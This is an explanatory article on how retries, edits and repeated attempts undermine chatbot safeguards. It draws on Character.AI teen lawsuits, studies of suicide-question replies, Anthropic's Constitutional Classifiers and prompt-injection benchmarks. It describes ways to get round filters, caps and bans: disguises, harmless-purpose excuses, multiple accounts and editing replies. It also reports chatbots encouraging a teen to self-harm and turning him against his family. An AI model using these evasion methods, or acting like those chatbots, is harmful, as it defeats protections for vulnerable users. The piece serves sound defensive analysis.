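In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the February suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users* describes her allegation that he had a months-long emotional and sexual relationship with one of the company's chatbots. Garcia says the chatbot role-played numerous sexual encounters with him in graphic language, according to Mashable's *Can a chatbot sexually abuse young users?* (2025).

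Michigan Public reported in December 2024 that two families in Texas had brought a second lawsuit. They allege that a bot encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and convinced him that his family did not love him. They call the conversations "ongoing manipulation and abuse" and blame the product's design.

In disputes of this kind, it can matter who wrote a character's lines. Michigan Public reported that Character.AI lets users edit a chatbot's response but labels the result "edited". The label distinguishes the user's words from the model's, but later unlabeled lines may still depend on an edit, because the model treats the edited text as its own earlier reply.

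In December 2024, Character.AI moved users under 18 to a separate model with stricter limits on romantic and suggestive content. It also restricted their ability to edit the chatbot's replies. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* explains that teenagers could use edits to get around the limits on suggestive content.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the editing restriction's effect. The restriction could only affect users the company knew were minors. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reported that the app had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, fewer than 10% of whom gave their age as under 18. Teenagers who had claimed to be adults presumably kept the adult version of the app.

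The nearest evidence comes from two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* (2025) reported in September that the groups had found bots discussing sex, self-harm and drugs with users whose age was given as 13 to 15. The editing restriction was then about nine months old, so the model had probably written most of these lines itself. This suggests that editing was not the only source of harmful content, but the research can't show whether the restriction had reduced the amount.

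Character.AI went much further on 29 October 2025, when it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and be limited to two hours a day until then. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company cited questions from regulators and was introducing a new age-checking system. According to eSafety's *Character.AI*, teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

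Under the ban, users the company identifies as minors have no chat in which to edit or regenerate a reply. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, called it a "good first step" but told Nolan that it left in place the design features that make users emotionally dependent, and that these features also affect adults.

A limit on adults' retries came later and for a different reason. In March 2026, Character.AI said it would cap swipes for free users to control its infrastructure costs, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Paying subscribers kept unlimited swipes, so the cap does not limit retries by vulnerable subscribers. Free users who reached the cap could continue by spending the app's own currency. Many users said the cap was ten swipes a day, but the company had not confirmed that figure.

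### Asking the same suicide question a hundred times

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues compiled 30 questions related to suicide, which clinicians rated by risk. The questions ranged from requests for national statistics to how to make an attempt succeed. In October 2024, the researchers sent each question 100 times to each of three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produced 9,000 replies. They counted a reply as direct if it gave the information requested and as indirect if it declined or directed the user elsewhere.

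404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that the researchers accessed the models through cloud services, so the results don't reflect any safeguards in the consumer apps. None of the models directly answered any question in the highest of five risk categories. GPT-4o mini and Claude answered every question in the lowest category every time.

The models were much less consistent in between. GPT-4o mini directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. The odds of a direct reply were about twice as high for Claude as for GPT-4o mini, and about a tenth as high for Gemini, according to HealthDay.

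The chance of a direct reply can differ greatly between questions, so an average such as 78% doesn't predict the result of a second try.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on six newer general-purpose models and on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, again with 100 replies per question, and gives the results for each question. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker. The team tested all the models through APIs, without system prompts or the products' other safeguards, and used a judge model to label the replies.

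Depending on the model, 10 to 18 of the 30 questions received a mix of direct and indirect replies, so a retry can change whether the user gets a direct reply. For each of the other questions, all 100 replies were of the same kind.

### What a second or third try changes

The table uses the measured share of direct replies as the chance of getting one on a single try, and shows the chance of getting at least one if the user regenerates once or twice.

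| Type of question | Model | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How methods compare in lethality | GPT-5 | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| Whether suicide can be justified | GPT-5.2 | 22% | 39% | 53% |
| Whether suicide can be justified | Kimi K2 | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Advice for the user's own suicidal thoughts | Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Advice for the user's own suicidal thoughts | GPT-5.2 | 80% | 96% | 99% |
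| Best online resources for suicidal thoughts | Ash | 25% | 44% | 58% |

The first three rows concern questions that clinicians rated as high risk, and the last three concern requests for help. Regenerating makes a direct reply more likely in both cases, but what the person gets depends on when they stop. Someone looking for dangerous information can keep regenerating past supportive replies until the model provides it, while a person who wants support may assume the first unhelpful reply is the only one available and close the app.

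A direct reply isn't always harmful. For example, a model could directly answer the question of whether suicide can be justified by saying no. Stamatis and colleagues warn that directness describes a model's behaviour and does not by itself measure safety.

A few retries would usually have achieved little on the six highest-risk questions. GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 each gave no direct replies in 600 attempts, 100 per question. With no direct replies in 100 attempts at a question, the chance of getting one on a single attempt is unlikely to be above about 3%. At that rate, three tries would produce a direct reply about 9% of the time.

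GPT-5.1 was an exception. It answered one of these six questions directly 81% of the time, while GPT-5 before it and GPT-5.2 after it never did in 100 attempts. For that question, the model version mattered far more than a second or third try. These results may not apply to the models OpenAI has released since.

Stamatis and colleagues also tested 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. This time the judge model labelled each reply as potentially harmful or not. The researchers then added a short sentence claiming a harmless purpose and tested the models again.

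On Kimi K2, the added sentence raised the share of harmful replies to the self-harm and suicide prompts from 12.7% to 58.1%. Sending each prompt twice without it would have produced at least one harmful reply no more than 24% of the time. On GPT-5.2, the share fell from 29% to 23%, so adding an excuse doesn't always work better than a plain retry.

Models were much more reliable on clearly unsafe requests, with all of them responding appropriately in nearly 100% of cases on a separate benchmark. They also did so in two long conversations in which the user kept giving new reasons for wanting information about self-harm or suicide. A few retries therefore seem to pose a risk mainly with questions that could come from a researcher, a worried relative or a person in crisis.

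### When the first reply is unhelpful

Making it harder to retry could also leave some people with a poor answer. McBain and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini tended not to respond directly to questions about getting help, even a low-risk one about online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered that question directly between 84% and 100% of the time. Ash did so only 25% of the time, although it was built for mental health support. But when users asked for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, Ash was the most direct of the seven models, at 93%.

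Indirect replies include those that ask how the person is feeling or direct them to a crisis line, which someone in danger may need more than the information they requested. The percentages therefore can't show how many first replies were inadequate. Stamatis and colleagues suggest having clinicians grade how appropriate the replies are.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that an open-source model did not consistently acknowledge a user's suicide risk and rarely invited the user to keep talking. The odds that the model would encourage the user to contact a specific resource were 27 times higher when a message disclosed suicidal thoughts than when it expressed hopelessness.

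This suggests that regenerating may not be the most useful kind of retry for someone who has only hinted at how bad things are, because the model would receive the same hint each time. Editing the message to state the danger plainly would probably do more to get them a referral to help, so removing the edit button could deprive them of a valuable option.

An app can also provide help that doesn't depend on which reply the model generates. Ash has a separate classifier that checks the user's messages for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. If it confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns. Regenerating a reply doesn't change the user's message, so a classifier that checks only the user's messages should give the same result.

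The classifier can miss people, however. In an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them but not in the other three, which all involved self-harm. In such conversations, the person depends on the model's reply, which a retry could make better or worse.

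## Retry limits, output filters and safety training compared

Besides using a separate classifier like Ash's, a company can make repeated attempts less dangerous by limiting how often people retry, checking each reply before showing it, closing the accounts of people who keep trying, or training the model to refuse more reliably. The formula for repeated attempts makes most of these measures comparable. If each attempt has a small chance p of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in N attempts is about 1 − e^(−Np), which depends only on the product Np. Cutting the number of attempts to a tenth therefore protects about as well as cutting p to a tenth. The two differ in how easily an attacker can undo them and how much they inconvenience honest users.

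Some defences also cut a harmful reply short, so that it helps the attacker less, and some make the attacker easier to identify.

| Defence | What it reduces | How an attacker gets round it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on retries | Attempts | New chats or accounts | Fewer alternative replies |
| Persistent refusal or stored reply | Attempts with the same prompt | Editing the prompt | Mistakes stay in place |
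| Rate limit | Attempts per hour | Waiting, or more accounts | Delays for heavy users |
| Output filter | Harmful replies that reach the user | Disguising the reply | Blocked harmless replies, computing cost |
| Bans after repeated flags | Attempts and anonymity | New accounts | Wrongful bans, less privacy |
| Safety training | p | Finding the remaining weak spots | Refusals of harmless requests |

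### Limits on retrying

In the earlier Beta distribution example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, 89% of requests succeed within 1,000 attempts, 74% within 100 and 41% within ten. Compared with 1,000 attempts, a cap of 100 would still allow most of the successes, and a cap of ten would allow about half. Caps help most with requests that the model already refuses almost every time. If a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, reducing the number of attempts from 1,000 to ten lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 1%. If a single attempt has a 20% chance, that figure is still 89% with ten attempts.

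A user can get around a cap on one reply or one conversation by opening a new chat and pasting in the same request. An account-wide cap is harder to get around, but in the Beta example, ten accounts with ten attempts each bring the success rate back to 74%, and a hundred accounts bring it to 89%. Anthropic says people who copy its models already run thousands of fake accounts. The same model may also be available through an API, a cloud platform and several resellers, and a cap in the app doesn't limit attempts there unless they all share a count.

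Making accounts harder to open helps because it makes repeated attempts more expensive. If each new account requires a phone number that costs a dollar and allows ten attempts, a thousand attempts cost $100. On GPT-4o-mini's API in 2024, a thousand attempts cost about 20 cents.

A company could avoid limiting most honest users by capping retries only after a refusal. Novelists, for example, could then regenerate a scene as often as they liked. The cap would still affect people whom the model had refused by mistake, including some who had asked for help with their own suicidal thoughts.

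A stricter version makes refusals persist, so that pressing the regenerate button returns the same refusal. This would stop plain resampling of a refused prompt but not best-of-N jailbreaking, which takes only one reply to each altered prompt. To cover edits, the product would have to detect whether a reworded message is still the same request. If it matched too broadly, it would also block a user who is refused song lyrics and asks for a summary instead.

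Storing replies can expose every user to the same harmful reply. Suppose 10,000 people send the same request once each, and p is 1%. Without stored replies, about 100 of them receive a harmful reply. If the service saves the first reply and gives it to everyone, there is a 99% chance that nobody receives a harmful reply and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is the same, but the company has only one reply to check. Unlike a cap, storage also works across accounts, but only when the whole input matches. A single changed character or a different earlier message prevents a match.

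Restricting an interface control works best when the control itself raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Rejecting prefills removes a powerful attack on a hosted model, but removing the temperature setting left the default at 1, and Anthropic's check on edited reasoning still lets a client reword an earlier message.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Output filters act on what the model writes and leave the buttons unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built as filters for Claude. The researchers first write a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules allow an explanation of high-school chemistry, for example, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes examples of both permitted and forbidden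 requests and replies. The researchers translate and paraphrase these, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train both classifiers on the results.

The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier updates its score after every token and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold, so the product can still display text as the model writes it.

In the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of them reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a commercial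 product.

A later version was practical. It lowered the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% is high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed on a model without safety training. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The later version required 23.7% more computation.

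Sharma and colleagues also tried to separate the contributions of training and filters, using a sample of prompts from the first test.

| Protection | Successful prompts |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Training appears to have almost no effect here because the prompts came from experienced attackers who were trying to get past a trained model. It would make far more difference with plain requests. Even without protection, the rate was only 16%, probably because many attackers had changed the question so much that the answer no longer counted as harmful.

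In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a system protected by its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page announcing the system, reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it, an average of nearly 900 each. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, since they saw an automated grade for each answer and Anthropic did not update the filters during the week.

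### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that the two filters could miss harm because each checked only half of an exchange. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others made the reply hard to interpret without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. This classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute.

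The researchers then reduced the compute required in two steps. First, they used a lightweight classifier to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A flag at the first stage led to a second check instead of a refusal, so the system could tolerate many false alarms. They later replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude has already computed while writing. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

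People tested each version by looking for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning jailbreaks that answered more than five of eight weapons questions in detail.

| System | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
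| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are clear, since Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It is much less certain that the last step made the system more robust. At the rate measured for the previous version, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one is weak evidence of improvement. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system during these tests. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

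Anthropic also describes an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two rates were measured differently. On the measure in the table, the original design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop to 0.05% was about a third.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, but refusals are not spread evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues saw more false alarms on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher may get refusals regularly while most users never see one.

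Anthropic's newer filters cover more subjects. On most interfaces, when a request to Claude Fable 5.1 is flagged, an older model answers it instead. This inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but calls the filters "quite sensitive" and frustrating. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains about the wide range of biology questions that trigger the fallback.

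The fallback can also help an attacker. Anthropic notes that the older models answer some requests that the newer one would have refused, though they may be less capable of causing harm.

### How a filter changes the number of attempts

Suppose the model gives a harmful reply on 1% of attempts and the filter catches 95% of harmful replies. If each miss is independent of the others, a harmful reply reaches the user on 0.05% of attempts. An attacker then needs about 1,386 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 69 without the filter. Under the old allowance of 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours, that would take 26 hours instead of less than an hour and a half.

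Real filters are unlikely to miss replies at random, because they may have trouble with a particular subject or disguise. The next table compares three filters that each catch 95% of harmful replies on average, with p set at 1% for every request before filtering.

| What the filter misses | Requests answered within 69 attempts | Within 1,386 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A random 5% of harmful replies | 3.4% | 50% |
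| Every harmful reply to one request in 20 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Every harmful reply in one disguise out of 20, which the attacker knows | 50% | nearly 100% |

If the filter misses only particular requests, retrying soon stops helping, because 95% of requests never succeed. If it misses a disguise that works on any request, it offers effectively no protection against anyone who knows that disguise. Finding the disguise may take many attempts, but an attacker has to find it only once and can then share it. This is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

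The same disguise may also make the model more likely to produce a harmful reply. If it raises p from 1% to 10% and the filter catches only half of the harmful replies, 5% of attempts succeed, and 14 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success.

Combining two filters helps only if they miss different harmful replies. Two filters that each miss 5% of these replies would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they always missed the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's scores. Averaging the probe's scores with one classifier's also blocked more attacks than averaging the scores of two classifiers.

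Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 shows that a good filter can matter little when the attacker has many attempts. In tests of prompt injection during coding tasks, two versions of an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, with and without probes that looked for hidden instructions.

| Attacker | Attempts that succeeded, without → with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, without → with probes |
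|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 |
| Stronger | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 |

The probes cut the success rate per attempt to less than a quarter in both tests. That protected 13 more scenarios against the standard attacker but only two more against the stronger one, because an attacker that succeeds once in eight attempts will nearly always succeed within 200. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker highly permissive because Gray Swan, which built it, trained it on the same 40 scenarios.

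When Fable 5.1 ran without probes, the stronger attacker succeeded only when a filter had sent the request to an older fallback model, which was easier to hijack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

### Replies that appear before a filter removes them

A filter reduces harm only if it acts before the user has read the reply. Some products display a reply while a filter is still checking it, then delete it if the filter flags it. Willison (2024), in *LLM Flowbreaking*, discusses reports of this in Microsoft Copilot and recalls watching Claude 2 delete an almost finished podcast transcript because the hosts had started talking about bomb threats. A user can copy the text or record the screen before the reply disappears. The reports also describe a way for users to prevent the check from running. Willison regards such deletions as closer to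 "safety theatre" than to a serious safeguard.

Anthropic's design stops the reply while the model is still writing it, so the user has less to copy, but it depends on the surrounding software. During the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or about 90 words, after the filter had flagged a reply. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced the result to this error.

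A company can avoid the problem by withholding each reply until the filter has checked all of it. Every user would then wait longer for the first word, including the great majority whose replies are harmless.

### Repeated flags and account bans

Rate limits slow an attacker down but don't cap the total number of attempts. Someone who needs 1,386 attempts can spread them over a month. But each harmful reply that the filter catches gives the company a reason to review the account, so making more attempts can increase the attacker's risk of being caught.

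If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each harmful reply, independently of the others, an attacker will have an average of 19 replies flagged before one gets through. If the company closes the account at the third flag, the chance that a harmful reply gets through first is at most 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, for any value of p and any number of attempts. A slower or less successful attacker takes longer to reach the third flag but is no more likely to get a harmful reply through before it.

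The rule is less effective when users are anonymous, because one attacker can open several accounts. An attacker with ten accounts can collect 30 flags before losing them all, and the chance that something gets through rises to 79%. An attacker who knows a disguise that the filter never detects collects no flags and keeps the account.

The rule could also punish honest users. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges at random, about 8% of honest users will have at least three false flags after 2,000 exchanges. Counting only flags from the latest 100 exchanges reduces the risk to about one in 50,000 for any given 100 exchanges. A toxicologist asking about poisons for work could still trigger three flags in an afternoon, which is a good reason to have a person review the account before closing it.

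Short of banning an account, Anthropic says it can add instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier flags possible misuse. It also says it investigates patterns of violations before acting against an account. The company runs slower, more powerful classifiers after the fact to look for jailbreak attempts. After the public test in 2025, it suggested watching for users who repeatedly trigger its filters and investigating them more closely.

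Software can also look for the repetition itself. A best-of-N attack leaves a thousand garbled versions of one question in a single account, a pattern few ordinary users produce. This check would work even when the filter misses every harmful reply, and comparing prompts across accounts might also connect those that belong to the same attacker. But the check could also mistake researchers for attackers, such as those who sent suicide questions to three models 100 times each.

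To find such patterns, a company has to keep what people write. Anthropic requires users of Fable to accept 30 days of data retention, which Zvi lists among the model's drawbacks. Users who give up more anonymity may get fewer refusals in return. For example, approved life scientists can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser biology filters.

### Training that lowers p everywhere and training that leaves weak spots

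Safety training lowers p directly, but two models with the same average p can carry different risks. Suppose one developer lowers p to 0.1% for every wording of a request. Another developer's model always refuses 999 out of 1,000 wordings but always answers the remaining one.

| Attacker | Same p for every wording | One weak wording in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerates one wording chosen at random, 100 attempts | 9.5% | 0.1% |
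| Uses a new wording each time, 100 attempts | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Copies a weak wording found by someone else, one attempt | 0.1% | 100% |

The model with a weak spot is much safer than the other model against someone who only presses the regenerate button, and equally safe against someone who edits at random. Once the weak wording appears on a forum, anyone can get an answer on the first attempt, but the developer can also see exactly what to fix. The other model's developer has no particular wording to fix and must make refusals more reliable in general.

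Anthropic's computer-use tests contain small examples of both patterns. The automated attacker made 2,800 attempts to hijack each model, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. Five attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning on, all in the same scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario. The difference could easily be chance, but a developer can learn more about what to do next from the list of scenarios than from the two success rates, 0.18% and 0.07%.

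Developers tend to train on the attacks they know. For instance, consistency training removed the measured effect of prefills in two models, while training against other jailbreaks only reduced it. A test that reuses the developer's training examples would therefore miss the remaining weaknesses.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measures a related gap. Many attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often report results for only one combination. Across two types of attack and three models, all the combinations together broke 18 to 33 percentage points more of the requests than the best single combination did. A developer who trained the model only against that combination would leave it vulnerable on many of the additional requests.

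### Reporting success by number of attempts

Readers cannot judge how well a model withstands persistence from one overall success rate for single attempts. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.67% of harmful election requests through its API. If the failures all came from requests that the model complies with every time, a hundred attempts at each request would succeed on only 0.33% of requests, but if every request had the same 0.33% chance of success on each attempt, they would succeed on 28%.

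Some published results show how additional attempts affect prompt injection. The July figures below come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and the September figures come from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. Both sets of figures use a benchmark by Gray Swan.

| Model | Test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | – | 20.0% |
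| Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | – | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | – | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The rate for Opus 5 at 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. Over the same period, the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, so comparisons between models are reliable only within one version of the test.

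These rates are much lower than the 63% recorded for Claude Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts in an earlier Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported rates as high as 92% for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The attacks differed between the tests, so the drop is not an exact measure of progress.

In mid-2026, most companies did not publish figures on how attack success grew with repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found such figures only in Anthropic's. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

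A common standard would need rules for counting attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the results for all of them with confidence intervals, so that a company cannot pick the most flattering one afterwards. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that attacks with the same number of attempts may use very different amounts of computing, since some use a second model to write each prompt.

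The effect of extra attempts on the reported success rate also depends on the metric. They can only raise ASR@N. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead retests each successful prompt and applies a stricter threshold as the number of retests grows, to exclude prompts that worked by luck. Going from one retest to ten can therefore lower the reported rate sharply. ASR@N is useful for someone who needs one answer, and the retested rate is useful for someone who wants a reliable method.

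The tests don't have to be expensive. Feng and colleagues predicted the results of 1,000 attempts from 100. Using 80 requests instead of 159 raised their average error from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points. In 2024, making 100 attempts at each of 159 requests cost between $3 and $34 per model, not counting the work of checking the replies. A company could therefore publish ASR@1, ASR@10 and ASR@100 for harmful chat requests with every release.

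A good record on such a test applies only to the attackers who took part. Willison (2026) makes this point about an assistant running on Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, that record would put p below about 0.05%. A more skilled attacker could have a much higher p from the first attempt. The number of attempts also doesn't measure how much damage a success would do, and Anthropic says no agreed framework exists for describing the severity of a jailbreak.

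### Which to fix first

The case for starting with the interface is that changes there are faster and more certain than training. A company can change its servers in a day, for all its models at once, and a server can reject every prefill. Training takes longer, may leave weak spots that nobody notices, and cannot bring p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to zero. If a cap cuts an attacker from 1,000 attempts to ten, training would have to cut p about 100-fold on every request to match it. Most people who retry by hand will not buy extra accounts to get around a cap, which matters especially in companion apps, where the person retrying may also be the one the reply would hurt.

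People who would start with safety training could argue that a determined attacker can get around a retry cap by opening more accounts, but this doesn't change p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Lowering p also helps in every app, API and reseller service that uses the model, and honest users keep their regenerate and edit buttons. The prompt injection results support this argument. Limiting attackers to one attempt instead of 15 lowers their success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 20.0% to 3.1%. Against Opus 5 in the same test, they succeed 2.0% of the time with all 15 attempts.

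The disagreement is largely about who is attacking. A retry cap suits a consumer app whose users retry by hand, and the developer can use it while still training a better model. It offers little protection against a script with a hundred accounts. To defend against that, a company needs a lower p, a filter and a way to recognise a returning attacker. The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on training.
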